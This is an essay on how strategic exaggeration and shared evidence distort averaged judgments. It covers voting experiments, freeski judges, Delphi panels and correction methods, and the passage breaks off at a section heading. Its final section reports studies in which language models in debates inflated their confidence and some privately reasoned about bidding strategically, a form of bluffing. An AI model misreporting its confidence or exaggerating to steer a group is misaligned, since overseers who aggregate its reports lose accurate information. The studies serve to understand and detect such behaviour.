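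Participants told the truth more often when it mattered. When everyone's ideals were visible, pivotal participants, whose ideal was the predicted outcome, were honest 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest.

People also earned more under the normalised median, averaging 39 points a round against 33 under the mean. Puppe and Rollmann chose ideals that gave both rules the same main equilibrium result, so the gap must come from behaviour away from that equilibrium. One likely reason is that mistakes did more damage under the mean. In a group of five, a member who picks the wrong extreme can shift a project's share of the budget by as much as 20 units under the mean, while a mistaken proposal often doesn't change a median. When everyone's ideals were visible, 35% of results under the mean could have been changed to make someone better off and nobody worse off, compared with 11% under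 the normalised median.

### Judges who favour their own country

Sports judges are useful to study because their scores are public and researchers can guess whom they might want to win. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, examined 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks along a channel of snow. Each judge scores a run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the final score was the mean of five judges' scores. Officials then enlarged the panel to six, occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores.

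When scores were combined by a plain mean, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.37 points more than the other judges gave the same run, after adjusting for each judge's strictness that season. They gave these skiers the panel's highest score about 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased judge on a panel of five.

This favouritism is very small. A judge who cared only about the result would give every compatriot 100, as the students in Cyprus might have done. An extra 0.37 points from one of five judges raises the mean by only 0.07. The bias was larger in the men's finals, where more was at stake, but still only 0.64 points. Freeski judges have good reason to be careful, because everyone can see their scores, a head judge looks for large discrepancies, and Krumer and colleagues think frequent outliers could harm a judge's career.

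Favouritism may not be strategic, since judges might sincerely prefer the style that coaches teach in their own country. Krumer and colleagues quote Zitzewitz's 2006 study of winter sports, which found larger national biases where scoring is more subjective, as in ice dancing and marks for artistic impression. This pattern fits both explanations, because subjective scoring leaves more room for honest differences in taste and also makes deliberate favours easier to hide. Similarly, studies of research grants find that applicants do better when they share an affiliation with a panel member, but the panel member may also understand their work better.

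The freeski rule change offers a better test, because a judge's sincere taste should not depend on how officials combine the scores. After trimming began, the average advantage judges gave compatriots fell from 0.37 to 0.13 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the men's finals it fell from 0.64 to 0.11. Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming removes biased scores and also makes judges more sincere.

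The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Across all the competitions, the estimated bias fell by 0.24 points with a standard error of 0.17, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The fall in the men's finals was statistically significant, but in the women's finals the estimated bias barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. Compatriot judges also still gave women skiers the panel's top score 21% of the time, compared with about 17% for an unbiased judge on a panel of six.

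Other things changed at about the same time. Of the 55 judges, 29 worked in the earlier period and 38 in the later one, so only 12 judged under both rules. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the change in judges. From the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert also warned head judges about large gaps between scores. Krumer and colleagues found no sign that judges' scores for the same run became more alike after this, which counts against the alert as the main explanation. They also calculate that adding a sixth judge could have reduced the measured bias by at most 20%, whereas the observed reduction was 66%.

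Even if trimming did change the judges' behaviour, they may have been trying to avoid embarrassment rather than thinking about their influence on the result. The new results sheets had a line through the dropped scores, so anyone could see which judge had been the outlier. That might have made a judge who favoured a compatriot out of loyalty more careful.

### People who choose their own targets

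*Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) reports a 2017 experiment that compared the mean and the median outside the laboratory. Puppe and Rollmann emailed 510 students in Karlsruhe, in groups of 17, and asked each group to divide €100 between a campus bike workshop and a campus garden. The money was real, but it went to the projects, not the voters. Half of the groups used the mean and half the median, and the invitation explained the rule.

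An extreme vote in this experiment could be sincere, since a keen cyclist might really want the workshop to get all €100. But the researchers assigned students to the mean or the median at random, so honest preferences should have been similar under both rules. If people exaggerated to move the mean, their votes should have been more spread out under it than under the median. Puppe and Rollmann expected this but found no significant difference. They conclude that strategic behaviour is much less common in the field than laboratory experiments suggest.

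These students voted only once and knew little about what the others wanted, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because most people in the laboratory were already misreporting in the first round, before they had any practice or information. The stakes may matter more. Laboratory participants earned more money if they moved the mean in the right direction, while students in the campus vote gained only a slightly better-funded garden or workshop. Taking part changed the mean by €4.48 on average. The students who answered an email about a donation may also have been more public-spirited than most. Since voting was voluntary, the sample may have been too small to reveal modest exaggeration.

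Many people who rate AI systems have even less reason to exaggerate than these students. A paid annotator who compares two chatbot answers may not know how the developers will combine the ratings, and may not care which answer wins. The laboratory experiments can't show how such a person behaves, because the experimenters gave everyone a target, explained the rule and paid people for getting their way.

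The laboratory results may also be a poor guide to experts who do have a stake. In the Cyprus experiment, voting for 1 when your target was 30 was more like opening low in a negotiation than lying about evidence, and people may be more reluctant to lie about evidence. The freeski judges were supposed to assess something real, and they favoured competitors by only a fraction of a point, but they worked in public with their reputations at risk. A security expert who gives an anonymous risk estimate, and whose budget depends on a high published figure, could exaggerate much more safely. None of these studies observed anyone in that position.

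## Can exaggeration help when everyone wants the right answer?

Suppose five people are estimating how many heads a biased coin will show in 100 flips, and all of them want the group's average to be as accurate as possible. All five have seen the same ten flips, six of which came up heads. One of them, the expert, has also seen ten more, four of which came up heads. If nobody knows anything else about the coin, the best estimate weights all 20 flips equally. Ten of them were heads, so the best estimate is 50.

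The four laypeople honestly report 60. The expert, who has seen all the evidence, honestly reports 50. The average is (4 × 60 + 50)/5 = 58. There are ten shared flips and ten private ones, but the shared flips have 90% of the weight in this average because they are the whole basis for the laypeople's reports and half the basis for the expert's.

To bring the average to 50, the expert has to report 10. This follows from the best-response formula for someone who wants to steer the average, 5 × 50 − 240 = 10, except that the expert's target is now the best estimate of the truth. Reporting 40 points below what the expert believes makes the group's average more accurate.

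### Why a bigger panel does not help

The error in the honest average is called shared-information bias. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, gives a formula for it. Let s be the estimate that the shared evidence supports and θ the truth. A layperson's report misses by s − θ. An expert gives private evidence a weight of ω, and that evidence is right on average, so an expert's report misses by (1 − ω)(s − θ) on average. If a share p of the panel are experts, the expected error of the average is

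(1 − pω)(s − θ).

With equal numbers of shared and private flips, ω is 1/2. One expert among five gives p = 1/5, so the average keeps 90% of the error in the shared flips. If everyone is an expert, it still keeps half. The number of people does not appear in the formula. A larger panel cancels more of the chance errors in the private evidence, but every new member has the same shared evidence.

Psychologists also use the term for a different problem. Tausczik and Boons, in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, describe it as the tendency of groups to concentrate on what all their members already know. The bias in an average arises even if the group never discusses anything.

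### Paying everyone for the accuracy of the average

In Peker's model, all reporters receive the same reward, which depends only on how close the average comes to the outcome. They know how many of them are experts and how much evidence each expert has, but not what the other experts have seen. Peker proves that there is a Nash equilibrium in which laypeople report honestly, experts give their private evidence extra weight, and the average equals the estimate of someone who had seen all the evidence.

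Panels with more experts need less exaggeration. If all five people have ten private flips each, there are 60 flips in total, and the ten shared ones should get a sixth of the weight. Averaging honest reports would give them half. In equilibrium, each expert gives five-sixths of the weight to their own flips, so an expert with an estimate of 60 from the shared flips and 40 from the private ones reports about 43 instead of 50. The lone expert had to report 10 because nobody else could help offset the four laypeople.

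This exaggeration is useful because the evidence overlaps. The unbiased member of Rausser and colleagues' faculty committee had no such reason to exaggerate, because each member had investigated a different quality and no finding was counted twice in the average.

However, the model has infinitely many equilibria, and reporters who expect different ones can make the average less accurate. In the coin example, the laypeople might discount the shared flips themselves and report 37.5 each. The expert should then report 100, and the average is again 50. But if the expert reports 100 while the laypeople honestly report 60, the average is 68, further from 50 than if everyone had reported honestly. Peker considers the equilibrium with honest laypeople the most relevant because it doesn't require them to do anything unusual.

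### Do people exaggerate to help the group?

Peker tested the idea online with 321 students living in the United States. For each of ten coins, every student saw ten shared flips and ten private ones, then estimated the number of heads in 100 flips. Some students earned a bonus of up to £3 for the accuracy of their own estimate. The others earned it for the accuracy of their group's average, in groups of 5, 10 or 30. The other group members were computer programs that reported the shared flips, and the students knew this.

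Students paid for their own accuracy showed no overall tendency to exaggerate. Compared with them, students paid for the group's accuracy pushed their reports further from the shared evidence, by an average of 4.5 points in groups of five, 6.5 in groups of ten and 3.8 in groups of thirty. The differences between group sizes could easily be due to chance.

These adjustments were in the right direction but mostly much too small. In a group of five, a student who saw six heads in the shared flips and seven in the private ones should estimate 65 but report 85. In larger groups, the best report was often outside the allowed range. Peker gives the example of a student in a group of ten whose shared flips suggest 30 and whose private flips suggest 60. The student's best estimate is 45, but bringing the average to 45 would take a report of 180. Reporting 45 would give an average of 31.5, and reporting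 100, the highest number allowed, would raise it only to 37.

The effect on the group was even smaller, because an extra 6.5 points from one member of a group of ten moves the average by only 0.65. If the two sets of flips point to figures 20 points apart, the average of the group's honest reports is 9 points from the best estimate, so a typical adjustment removes less than a tenth of the bias. Students' adjustments also varied widely, and the payment rule explained only about 2% of that variation. Few students exaggerated consistently.

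Peker's second experiment, with 293 participants, replaced the programs with people. Each of 81 experts belonged to a group with nine laypeople, who saw only the shared flips and earned money for their own accuracy. Experts paid for the group's accuracy pushed their reports 3.4 points further from the shared evidence than experts paid for their own. But they also moved the wrong way, toward the shared evidence, more often than the other experts. Peker suggests that some experts found the laypeople hard to predict or the payment rule confusing.

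Another 81 experts competed in groups of ten for a single £18 prize, which went to the closest estimate. Tied winners split the prize, which gave contestants a reason to differ from one another, though a weak one in such small groups. They departed from their best estimates fairly often, but almost as often toward the shared evidence as away from it. On average, their adjustments were no different from those of experts paid for their own accuracy.

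Peker set the prize so that contestants would earn about as much as experts who exaggerated by the right amount for their group. Contestants earned £1.78 on average, but the experts paid for group accuracy earned only £1.27, another sign that they had not exaggerated enough.

Both experiments made the problem about as easy to spot as possible. Each group had only one expert, who knew how many other members there were and that the others had seen only the shared flips. Peker expects coordination to be harder with several experts.

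### What the expert has to know

Suppose that three of the five people in the coin example each have ten private flips that suggest 40, and each thinks they are the only expert. All three report 10, the two laypeople report 60, and the average is 30. The best estimate from all 40 flips is 45, so the average is off by 15 points. Honest reports would have averaged 54, which is off by 9. If the three had known about one another, each would have reported 35 and the average would have been 45.

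Real experts may find it hard to tell which part of their knowledge is private. Two security analysts, for example, may have read the same confidential report without knowing that the other had. AI judges could have a more basic difficulty. If they agree because they make the same mistakes, each judge may have little private evidence to emphasise and no way to recognise it. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

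For exaggeration to help, the overseer also has to use a plain average. If the overseer takes the median of the reports in the coin example, the result is 60 whether the expert reports 50 or 10. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest reports also gives 60. So rules that prevent a lone strategist from steering the result also prevent a lone expert from correcting it. If the overseer looks at the individual reports, the expert will appear to have a very strange view of the coin, unless the expert can explain the 10.

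### Asking for a second number

An overseer can instead ask for honest reports and make the correction afterwards. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose asking each person for their own best estimate and a prediction of everyone else's average estimate. The predictions show how much of the evidence people think they have in common.

Suppose every expert on a large panel has seen the same ten coin flips, which suggest 60, and ten private flips, which average 40 across the panel. The true figure is then very close to 40, but honest estimates average 50. Each expert knows that the others' estimates give half their weight to the shared flips and half to private flips the expert hasn't seen. The expert's best guess about those unseen flips is their own estimate of the coin, which averages 50 across the panel. Predictions of the others'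 estimates therefore average 55, halfway between 60 and 50.

The estimates are 5 points lower than the predictions, which tells the overseer that the private evidence points downward. Palley and Soll's simplest correction, the minimal pivot, moves the average by the size of this gap:

minimal pivot = 2 × average estimate − average prediction = 100 − 55 = 45.

In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) recommends moving it twice as far, which here gives 40, the right answer. Rilling proves that, in large crowds that fit the model, doubling never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average, whatever the share of experts and however strong their private evidence. Rilling also proves that no larger correction of this kind has that guarantee.

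Neither correction goes far enough in the five-person example. Everyone would predict 60 for the others, so the minimal pivot is 56 and Rilling's version is 54. To reach 50, the overseer would have to move the average by four times the gap, and they couldn't tell from the reports that four is the right number.

Rilling compared the methods on twelve datasets in which people estimated calories, grocery prices and the bias of coins, or gave probabilities for basketball results and trivia questions. The doubled correction beat the plain average in all twelve. For coins where only some people had private flips, the doubled correction cut the typical error from 12.8 points to 9.4, and the minimal pivot cut it to 10.7. For calories, the doubled correction reduced the error by only about 9%. The median did worse than the plain average in ten of the twelve datasets, so using it to protect against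 exaggeration may reduce accuracy somewhat when people are honest.

In the Palley and Soll coin experiment, people's answers did not follow the model exactly. Both the estimates and the predictions drifted toward 50, probably because some participants assumed that coins are fair. The minimal pivot helped more with coins that were close to fair than with heavily biased ones.

The correction does harm if the reporters have already made it themselves. Suppose the expert in the five-person example reports 10 to help the group, while everyone still predicts an average of 60 for the others. The plain average is then 50, which is correct. The minimal pivot changes it to 40 and the doubled version to 30, both further from the truth than the 58 that uncorrected honest reports would have given. An overseer who plans to correct the average needs to tell the reporters, and should not pay them for the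 accuracy of the uncorrected figure. *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, another 2022 paper by Peker, proposes a related correction and pays people separately for the accuracy of their estimate and of their prediction, so that honesty about both is an equilibrium.

Pivoting also gives more power to anyone who wants to steer the result. By raising their estimate and lowering their prediction, a reporter can move the result up to three times as much under the minimal pivot as under a plain average, and up to five times as much under the doubled version. The method therefore suits panels whose members have no stake in the answer.

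No correction can work for every panel. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that no rule for combining experts' forecasts can offer a meaningful guarantee of accuracy if there are no limits on how their evidence overlaps. The paper obtains guarantees by restricting the overlap.

### Compromise before averaging

Reports can also overlap because people have heard one another's views. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should usually give their own opinion no more weight than the opinion of anyone else equally likely to be right. If Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, an equally good judge, thinks 40%, both should move to 60%.

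Lewis points out that this can distort a group's view. Suppose Beatrice moves to 60% but Adam stays at 80%. Charlie looks at the tree and independently arrives at 40%. He averages that with the other two figures and gets (80 + 60 + 40)/3 = 60%. The average of the three original opinions is (80 + 40 + 40)/3, or about 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because Beatrice's 60% is already the average of her original opinion and Adam's.

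An overseer who averages the three current reports makes things worse. The reports are 80%, 60% and 60%, so their mean is about 67%, and Adam's original opinion gets two-thirds of the weight. If all three people had moved to the average of their original opinions, the overseer's average would still have been 53%. The distortion arises because only some people compromise, and it favours those who don't.

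Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two figures separate: what they would conclude from the evidence on their own, and what they believe after taking other people's opinions into account. The first is usually more useful to report. If the overseer asks Beatrice what she now believes and she repeats 40%, she is exaggerating, even though her answer makes the average more accurate. The same answer would be honest if the overseer had asked for her own reading of the evidence.

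The same problem arises in professional panels whose members consult one another first. In *Combining Combined Forecasts*, Fernandes (2026) models experts who exchange information through a network before they report, and finds that the resulting correlation between their forecasts affects how well combining them works, even if none is biased.

Compromise can do a different kind of harm when a group has chosen its decision rule to avoid a particular mistake. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen, in *When Conciliation Frustrates the Epistemic Priorities of Groups*, describe a jury that convicts only if every juror believes the defendant is guilty. This rule lets some guilty people go free to protect the innocent.

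Suppose a group of ten uses such a rule and each member has a 70% chance of being right. Five members think a claim is 90% likely to be true, and the other five think it is 40% likely. The group does not accept the claim because its members are not unanimous. They then learn that they disagree, and all move to 65%. Now everyone believes the claim, so the group accepts it, although nobody has produced new evidence.

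If confident members are no more reliable than hesitant ones, a five-to-five split means the claim has a 50% chance of being false. Without compromise, the group could accept a false claim only if all ten members were independently wrong, which has a probability of about 0.000006. Each member responded reasonably to the disagreement by compromising, but together they removed this protection against accepting a false claim.

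Compromise can also harm a group with the opposite rule. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen describe an anti-terror unit that treats a threat as real if even one member believes in it. If that member compromises with doubtful colleagues, the unit may miss the warning its rule was meant to catch. Under majority voting, a confident minority of four can win over a hesitant majority of five, which makes the group less reliable if confidence is no guide to accuracy. When confident people are more reliable, the harm under unanimity is smaller, and under majority voting it may disappear.

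A plain average would behave differently from the votes in these examples. If five members of a group report 90 and five report 40, the mean is 65, and it stays 65 if they all change their reports to 65. But the overseer can then no longer see that the group was split, which matters if a single high estimate of danger should prompt a closer look.

Skipper and Steglich-Petersen propose combining members' first-order judgments, meaning their views of what the evidence supports, leaving aside the mere fact that others disagree. This is close to Lewis's remedy. Members could still share evidence and criticise one another's arguments, and a juror who learned of a new alibi could change their judgment. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen acknowledge that getting people to report such judgments may be difficult in practice. One way would be to collect estimates before anyone sees the others' figures,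 although those estimates would not yet benefit from the discussion.

Making first-order judgments fully independent would not remove shared-information bias. The five people in the coin example never spoke to one another, but their honest average was still 8 points too high.

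## Do rounds of feedback make people hold their ground?

In the Delphi method, a facilitator asks each member of a panel for a private estimate, sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, and invites them to revise. After two or more rounds, the facilitator takes the average or median of the latest answers. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of Delphi research lists anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and statistical pooling as the method's four components.

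RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, developed the method early in the Cold War. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States.

A reporter who wants to steer the result can use feedback to decide which way to shift their answer. But most people in Delphi experiments aren't trying to steer the result, and when they change their answers, they usually move toward the group.

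### Holdouts and swingers

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the procedure on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, saw the group's median and quartiles (the cutoffs for the lowest and highest quarter of answers), and answered again. The new median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and equally accurate on 80. When two groups answered again without feedback, 13 of their 40 medians improved and 16 got worse, so a second attempt alone did not help.

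Dalkey divided the students into "holdouts", who kept their first answer to a question, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. Suppose the truth is 90, two holdouts report 90 and two swingers report 50. The average is 70, and it rises to 80 if the swingers move to 70. If the truth were 50, the same move would make the average less accurate, so the method depends on holdouts knowing more.

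People who hold their ground may only appear to know more. Most of Dalkey's holdouts had little reason to move because their first answers were already near the median, which tends to be fairly accurate. But among people who started equally far from the median, those further from the truth still moved more, though this effect was much weaker than the pull of the median. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much, because their disagreement shrank by more than their errors did.

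Two later experiments with clinicians fit the theory. *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* and *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* both report that less accurate clinicians made larger revisions after seeing their peers' assessments. The first reports a correlation of 0.66. Part of such a correlation may arise because people who are far from the truth are often far from their peers too, so they have further to move.

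Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) tried to improve a group's answer by using the people who held their ground, in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 144 people, in groups of 12, estimated Swiss statistics before and after seeing information about the others' estimates. On a logarithmic scale, people moved on average slightly more than halfway toward the group. Some did not move, others moved the whole way, and a few moved away from the group.

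The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 km long. The geometric mean of the whole crowd's estimates was only 302 km, while the people who resisted influence gave 714 km. That result depends partly on how Madirolas and de Polavieja picked the resisters, because they gave weight only to subgroups whose estimates differed significantly from the crowd's. Another way of identifying resisters gave between 422 and 512 km, still closer than the crowd's estimate. Selecting people by their stated confidence did not improve the estimate.

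People can also hold their ground too often. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events. Whatever a participant answered, the feedback showed twice as many people disagreeing as agreeing, with reasons on both sides. Even so, participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed more often, but initial confidence made no clear difference.

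These changes made answers wrong about as often as they made them right, so overall accuracy did not improve. But most first answers were right, so people abandoned wrong answers at a higher rate. For example, if 70 of 100 answers are right and five change in each direction, people abandon 7% of the right answers and 17% of the wrong ones. The holdouts could therefore have known more on average even though the feedback did not help the group.

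### What feedback tells a strategic reporter

Li and colleagues point out that a reporter who wants to steer the average can work out a best response from the others' latest reports without knowing their targets. If reporters take turns responding this way, their reports approach a Nash equilibrium.

For example, three reporters might have targets of 30, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their honest reports would average 53.3. The reporter who wants 80 revises first, then the one who wants 30, then the one who wants 50. Each reports three times their target minus the other two reports, or the nearest end of the scale if the result falls outside it.

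| Target | Calculation | New report | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 240 − (30 + 50) = 160 | 100 | 60 |
| 30 | 90 − (50 + 100) = −60 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 150 − (0 + 100) = 50 | 50 | 50 |

After that, nobody wants to change their report again. In any later round, all three would look like holdouts, even though two of them are exaggerating as much as the scale allows. An overseer who gave holdouts extra weight would reward those two for exaggerating.

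In a Delphi round, everyone revises at once, so the three reports would go to 0, 40 and 100 in the second round and to 0, 50 and 100 in the third. Li and colleagues' result assumes that reporters take turns, so it does not guarantee that simultaneous revisions will eventually stop changing the reports.

The facilitator's summary gives reporters most of what they need to work out their best response. Someone who reported 80 and learns that the average of three reports is 53.3 can work out that the other two add up to 80. A median of 50 reveals less, but it still implies that the other two add up to no more than 100. To bring the average up to 80, this reporter would have to report at least 240 − 100 = 140, so they should report the maximum of 100 in either case. When the summary is a median, only the person in the middle would need to guess the others' total.

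A strategist can also use the first round to change what honest people believe. Suppose four of five experts think an attack has a 10% chance of success, and the fifth reports 60% to make the danger look greater. The average is 20%. If the four see that average and move halfway toward it, they report 15%. If the fifth repeats 60%, the final average is 24%. If the facilitator had shown them the median of 10% instead, the four would have had no reason to move, and the average would have stayed at 20%.

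### Anonymity helps honest outliers and exaggerators

RAND used anonymous questionnaires to stop dominant people from swaying a group. In one of Dalkey's experiments, groups using the questionnaires were more accurate than face-to-face groups on 13 of 20 questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anonymity does not remove all pressure to agree. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed social psychology research and concluded that people may still follow a majority they cannot see. Panellists may also treat confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

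Dalkey thought that anonymity and shared responsibility freed people from their inhibitions. That helps an honest expert with an unpopular view, but it also helps someone who wants to exaggerate, because an anonymous panellist does not face the public embarrassment that may have restrained the freeski judges.

A facilitator could hide names from the panel but keep a private record of who reported what. Panellists would be free of pressure from colleagues, and the facilitator could still check whether someone's errors repeatedly favoured their employer. None of the experiments above tested this on people with a stake in the result.

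### Reasons, medians and the number of rounds

Facilitators often ask panellists with unusual answers to explain them. This lets an honest expert share evidence that the others lack, whereas an exaggerator has to invent a plausible case. But writing an explanation takes effort, and an honest expert may move closer to the group to avoid it. An exaggerator who argues well may also welcome the chance to persuade the others.

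The evidence is mixed on whether sharing reasons improves accuracy. Dalkey asked people whose answers lay outside the middle half of the previous round to give reasons, then sent a summary to the whole group. The group's answers improved no more than those of a group that saw only numbers. The panellists could offer only further opinions, and Dalkey suspected that hard information might work better. Rowe, Wright and McColl's *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005) found that people became more accurate after seeing either statistics or arguments than after seeing neither, according to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*.

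*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that people followed others substantially more when they saw a single average than when they saw the separate estimates. Showing people an average can therefore increase agreement without giving them new evidence. A few huge estimates can also inflate an arithmetic mean. In Madirolas and de Polavieja's data, people who saw only this mean raised their estimates on average, while those who saw every estimate did not.

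Dalkey suggested telling each person only their percentile, the share of the group that had given a lower answer. People would then have no precise figure to copy. But someone who wanted a high average and learned that they were near the top would still know that the others were pulling the average down.

Limiting the number of rounds does little harm to an honest panel. Dalkey observed in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most convergence happens between the first round and the second. In one of the 1968 experiments, answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse.

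Extra rounds can make strategic reports much more extreme. Suppose three reporters want the average to be 50, 55 and 60. They report those numbers honestly in the first round, then all revise at once in response to the previous round. Their second reports are 35, 55 and 75, and their third are 20, 55 and 90. The average is 55 every time, but the gap between the highest and lowest reports grows from 10 to 70. Stopping after one revision would limit this growth, although reporters who could already guess one another's views might exaggerate from the start.

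Repeated rounds can also entrench an honest mistake. Tolon asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes and gave them misleading feedback about the group's answers. Most moved toward the false group answer. Further rounds strengthened the effect, and participants mostly became more confident.

### Panels whose members have something to gain

Direct evidence of strategic exaggeration in Delphi panels is thin. The closest comes from a panel that evaluated reforms of agriculture and forestry policy.

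In *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds*, Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016) found that interest-group representatives kept their opinions on the agricultural measures more often than officials, researchers and people from other non-governmental organisations did. Age, gender and education did not explain who changed their opinions.

That is what we would expect if the representatives were trying to steer the result. But they may also have known more about the measures, or felt bound by their organisation's position. Some questions were about what policy ought to do, and Dalkey noted that people seem to converge very little when expressing personal values.

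Another hint comes from *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025), which analysed five national technology surveys from Japan, Germany, the UK and Russia. In the second round, experts' ratings of each topic's importance shifted systematically and, in most cases, became more spread out. The ratings tended to rise, according to *Delphi Paradox*, a summary from HSE, the Russian university where the study originated.

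Researchers who expect a survey to guide funding have a reason to rate their own field highly. *Self Interest and Scientists* (2016), a conference abstract about Russian and Japanese experts, reports that under certain circumstances their answers consistently shifted over time in favour of their own interests. It does not give the size of the change. Strategic reporting could explain both the higher ratings and the wider spread, but so could a change in who answered the second round. HSE lists overconfidence, deference to authority and badly worded questions among the possible causes.

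Other survey results look more like ordinary convergence. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that asking experts in Japan the same questions again narrowed the range of answers on about half of the topics, especially for developments the experts expected to take a long time. These answers were dates, and experts may gain less by changing a date than by raising a field's importance rating.

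Panels of AI systems have not yet filled the gap, because assigning a panellist a role does not give it a target for the panel's average. Researchers can assemble these panels cheaply by giving one model different instructions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes 50 virtual experts, all run on GPT-4o-mini, with 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used the same model for the facilitator and the panellists.

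Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran panels of five experts simulated by AI to predict how well AI agents would do on cybersecurity tests. For the two leading models they used, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. But these accuracy tests had only one round, so the panelists had no feedback to resist. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated earlier studies of human experts, where the main question was whether the AI panels would agree with the human ones.

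### Telling knowledge, stubbornness and strategy apart

An unchanged answer looks the same whatever the reason for it. An overseer could learn more by checking the answer later, or by varying the feedback and the rule for combining reports:

| Reason for holding | When the truth is known | If the others' reports rise | If a median replaces the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The answer is usually closer than those of people who moved | Little change without new evidence | No change |
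| Stubbornness | The answer is no closer than other people's | No change | No change |
| Strategy | The error favours the reporter's interests | The report falls, unless it is already at an end of the scale | A reporter near the middle becomes more honest |

The feedback test works because a strategist has to offset the others. If their reports add up to 10 points more, the strategist's best response is 10 points lower, whereas someone who learns from the group would move up. The few people in Madirolas and de Polavieja's data who moved away from the group acted as a strategist would, but had no obvious reason to want a particular figure for Swiss crime or population.

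AI panels would make these tests easier. Lorenz and Fritz note that researchers can return an AI panel to the same point in a conversation and change one input. Researchers could therefore give identical panellists different feedback, or tell some that the result will be a mean and others that it will be a median.

Checking answers against the truth cannot show whether an expert exaggerated on purpose or through wishful thinking. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* discusses desirability bias, the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it. An expert with this bias makes errors that favour their interests but believes every figure they report. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* describes an experiment that asked forecasters how desirable they found the outcomes. Such ratings would help an overseer see whether errors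 favour the outcomes forecasters want, but not whether those errors are deliberate.

Asking for a second, confidential estimate would come closer to revealing the motive. The facilitator could promise to leave it out of the average and to reward its accuracy once the answer was known. A wishful thinker would give the same figure again, while a strategist who trusted this promise would have a reason to give a different one.

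## Do AI agents exaggerate or hold their ground in groups?

An AI agent may overstate its case because it benefits from doing so, as a person might, or because its training favoured confident answers. Experiments have found both, as well as agents that give up correct answers too easily. Few of these experiments average the agents' reports, so applying their results to averages takes care.

### Confidence that rises during a debate

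Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models argue over six policy motions in 60 debates of three rounds each. After each speech, the model that gave it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the bets should average about 50. They averaged 72.9 at the start and 83.3 at the end, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their own chance above 75%.

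In three further versions of the experiment, each model debated a copy of itself:

| Version | Average opening bet | Average final bet |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, told that the odds were exactly even | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Copies, bets shown to both sides | 63.5 | 74.2 |

Each average comes from 120 bets, one for each side of 60 debates. These bets provide less evidence than 120 independent ones would, because the same ten models and six motions recur throughout.

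The models' bets rose by 10.7 points when the opponent could see them and by 11.1 when they were private. This looks much more like overconfidence than strategy, because bluffing should have raised the public bets more. Some models did write in their private reasoning that they were choosing a bet for strategic reasons, which is a sign of bluffing. But when the reasoning contained a numerical estimate, the bet exceeded it about as often in private (14.8% of cases) as in public (15.7%).

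The timing of the bets may have contributed to the rise. Both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, so each model bet just after making its own case and before reading the opponent's latest speech. When Prasad and Nguyen prompted models to consider why the opponent might win, the rise shrank to about 3 points. That also fits overconfidence, since a bluffing model would already have recognized the opponent's strengths.

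The experiment used models from early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have repeated it with their successors. But *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study from later that year in which two models debated questions about cause and effect, found a similar pattern. A model that changed its answer usually became more confident, and one that defended its answer did not become less confident.

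Such confidence ratings contain little information about who is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were correct. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores, depending on the model, were exactly 100. An overseer who weighted answers by these scores would count the answers almost equally, and a strategic agent would have no room to exaggerate.

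### When a higher report pays

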